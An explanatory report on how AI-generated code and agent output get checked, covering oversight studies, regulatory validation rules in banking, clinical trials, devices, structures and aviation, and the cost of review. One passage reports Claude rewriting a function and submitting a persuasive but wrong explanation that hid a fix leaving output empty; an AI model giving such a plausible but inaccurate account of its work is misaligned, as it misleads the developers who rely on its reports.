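Users who can't read code have to rely on a description of what it does. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed such descriptions to marketing and sales staff. They warned participants that the AI system (Llama 3.1 70B) often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most. In one task, the request was for the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the code tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed. When the description was broken into numbered steps, eight of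 nine noticed, but when each step also came with suggested alternatives, only four of nine did. The groups are too small to rule out chance as the cause of these differences.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers had corrected the descriptions to match the code. An ordinary description may state what the code was meant to do rather than what it does. If the description reads "total value of shipped orders" and the query counts one order twice, the description gives a reader no sign of the error.

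Better displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes if they visited four times. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer despite human supervision. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

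People may contribute most by checking whether a result makes sense in the real world. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' recorded errors. These rates aren't comparable with those above, because the agents often caught an error before the scientist could. The agents tended to find faults in code and logs, while the scientist noticed results that were physically implausible. When the scientist supplied a wrong distance between sample and detector, an agent exposed the error by using a calibration material with known properties.

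Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a wrong but persuasive bug fix. Vendetect, a program that looks for code copied from one project to another, crashed while a developer was using it. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function, rewrote it and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The crash stopped, and even Vendetect's author found the explanation plausible. But the program's output was now empty, which a user could easily have read as proof that nobody had copied anything. The existing tests failed, which revealed the fault. The real cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the developer's Mac could not distinguish.

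### What the rules require

Banks, drug companies and engineering firms already have to check important calculations. For banks, the main texts are the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, and the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023). None of the rules below has separate requirements for AI-written code, and several are older than language models.

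| Rule | Who checks | How independent | Small scripts and spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve guidance, US banks | Experts with the standing to get a model changed | Enough to stay objective | Simple arithmetic is outside |
| Prudential Regulation Authority principles, UK banks | Model validators | Independent of the developers | Partly inside |
| ICH E6(R3), clinical trials, 2025 | Whoever the trial's sponsor chooses | Not specified | Inside if they produce trial results |
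| FDA software assurance guidance, device factories, 2025 | The manufacturer | Not specified | Inside if custom formulas affect production or quality |
| IEC 62304, medical device software, amended 2015 | The manufacturer | Not specified | Inside only if part of a device |
| EN 1990, building structures, 2002 | Depends on the harm a failure could do | From self-checking to a separate organisation | Design calculations are inside, whatever the tool |
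| DO-178C and DO-330, aircraft software, 2011 | The developer's verification staff | A different person from the author, for the most critical steps | Inside if their unchecked output replaces a required step |

### Bank models

The US guidance of April 2026 replaced SR 11-7, which had set expectations for banks since 2011. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

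Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the influence to get changes made. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. In an emergency a bank may use a model before validating it, but should then limit its use or watch it more closely.

The guidance covers errors in models, which it defines as methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, and software that only follows fixed rules. JPMorgan's value-at-risk calculation would count as a model, even though it was in a spreadsheet. A report that adds euros to dollars without an exchange rate would probably be excluded, although the error could be just as large.

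The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI models, because they are new and changing quickly. That exclusion covers AI systems that a bank uses as models, but it doesn't clearly extend to an ordinary credit-risk model whose code an AI system wrote. Such a model presumably needs the same validation as any other. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they planned to ask banks about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

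In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) limited its model risk management principles to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. FIN.'s *BoE publishes policy statement on model risk management principles for banks* lists the five principles, the fourth of which is independent validation. According to the consultancy Broadstone (2024), the principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to offline spreadsheet calculations and to tools that staff build for themselves. If so, they cover some of the work that the US definition leaves out.

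Neither text gives evidence of how many errors validation finds, and a required review can fail. JPMorgan's model review group approved the faulty value-at-risk model in January 2012, nine months after US regulators issued SR 11-7.

### Clinical trials and medical devices

Drug companies often use double programming for the main results of a trial. A second programmer independently codes the analysis from the same written plan. Software then compares the two sets of results value by value, and the programmers investigate every difference.

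ICH E6(R3), the current international guideline on running clinical trials, requires documented quality control of statistical programming but lets the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) choose the method. International guidelines don't require double programming, in which two programmers independently produce the same results and compare them, but many sponsors use it for the most important results and review the rest more lightly.

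There is little published data on how many errors double programming catches. Like any independent reimplementation, it can expose an ambiguous instruction, but not a mistake in the plan or data that both programs use.

A trial of support for patients with chronic lung disease, published in *JAMA* in 2018, shows why it matters which data a second program starts from. While preparing the data, someone recoded the two groups from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1 and swapped them by mistake. The paper reported that the support programme had roughly halved hospital visits, but patients who received it actually had about twice as many. The researchers retracted the paper in 2019 and published a corrected version. A second program could have exposed the error only if it started from the original group assignments, because the prepared file would have led it to the same wrong result.

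Using AI assistants could weaken double programming without breaking any rule. If both programmers ask AI models to write the code, both programs could contain the same mistake because of the correlated errors described earlier.

For medical devices, IEC 62304 classifies software by the harm it could do. Class A software can't cause injury, class B could cause minor injury, and class C could cause serious injury or death. The manufacturer has to do more design and testing for the higher classes, but the standard doesn't specify who does the work. An insulin dose calculator like Omnipod's would need far more testing than a screen that displays the time.

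The FDA's guidance applies to the software that manufacturers use to make devices and manage quality. It scales testing to risk, including for spreadsheets. A manufacturer that only records temperatures in a spreadsheet may need to do little beyond setting it up. If the spreadsheet has a custom formula used to judge whether a curing process is working, the manufacturer may have to validate the formula. Adding a formula to an existing spreadsheet can therefore change how much checking it needs.

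### Structures, simulations and aircraft

An advisory annex to EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, describes three levels of checking. For minor structures, designers may check their own work. For ordinary buildings, someone else in the same organisation should check it. Where failure could kill many people, as in a concert hall, the annex recommends a check by a separate organisation.

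This independence applies to people and firms but not to their tools. Two firms that use the same structural software can repeat the same error. In 2016, for example, a British building control officer kept seeing designs produced with a faulty program. The simple hand calculations that CROSS recommends would be a better safeguard against that kind of error.

Engineering societies distinguish between verification and validation of simulations. Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with physical experiments. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes standards for both, which are voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them. Verification includes convergence tests, which would probably have exposed the error in the Sleipner A analysis.

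Aviation has the most detailed rules on independent review. DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, assigns each program a level according to what its failure could cause. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must verify 30 of them. Level D, where the effects would be minor, has 26, of which only 2 need an independent check.

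Its companion, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use. A tool must be qualified, or formally shown to work, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. An AI coding assistant doesn't need to be qualified if its code goes through all the usual checks. If developers skipped those checks, they would have to qualify the assistant, which would be very hard because it can answer the same request in different ways.

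Strict rules for one part of a system may leave other parts poorly checked. The unit error in the Mars Climate Orbiter mission was in ground software, and NASA's investigators listed inadequate verification of that software among the contributing causes. Comparing one output file with the written specification could have exposed the error before launch.

### The cost of checking

Thorough checking can cancel out the time that AI saves. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a program by hand and one hour with an AI system. If a colleague then spends ten hours independently reimplementing it, the total is eleven hours, one more than writing it by hand without a check. But a company that already double-programs would otherwise spend twenty hours, so it still saves nine. Judging whether AI saves time therefore depends partly on how much checking human-written code should have had all along.

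In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, the AI tool saved time on writing but hardly increased the number of correct answers. People with the tool produced 4.6 per hour and people without it produced 4.2, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Organisations under pressure to produce more may check less. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown by half.

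| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, so this measure would miss most silent errors. The company makes customer-support software, where a wrong number usually matters less than in a dose calculation.

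The usual reply is that checking should match the harm a wrong number could do. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating work to an agent. The US bank guidance, IEC 62304 and DO-178C all scale their demands to risk. In simplified form, a check is worth its cost if

chance of an error × share of errors the check finds × loss from an error > cost of the check

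If a program has a 5% chance of containing a serious error and a reviewer finds 40% of such errors, a $200 review pays for itself when an error would cost more than $10,000. At the same detection rate, even a 1% chance of the error that left Moonwell with about $1.78 million in bad debt would have justified spending about $7,000 on review, though a single test against the market price would have cost far less.

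Targeting doubtful answers can further reduce the amount of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, probably because the second system was better at flagging doubtful answers. Targeting helps less with silent errors if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

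Scaling also requires someone to estimate the harm before the error occurs, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Moonwell's change was a routine switch of price feeds, and Reinhart and Rogoff's average was one formula in a research spreadsheet. A script written for a single report may become the basis of a monthly forecast without anyone deciding this. The US guidance partly addresses the problem by having banks list the models they consider immaterial and watch for changes in how staff use them. A spreadsheet that does only simple arithmetic doesn't have to be on that list, so nobody may be responsible for noticing when it becomes important.
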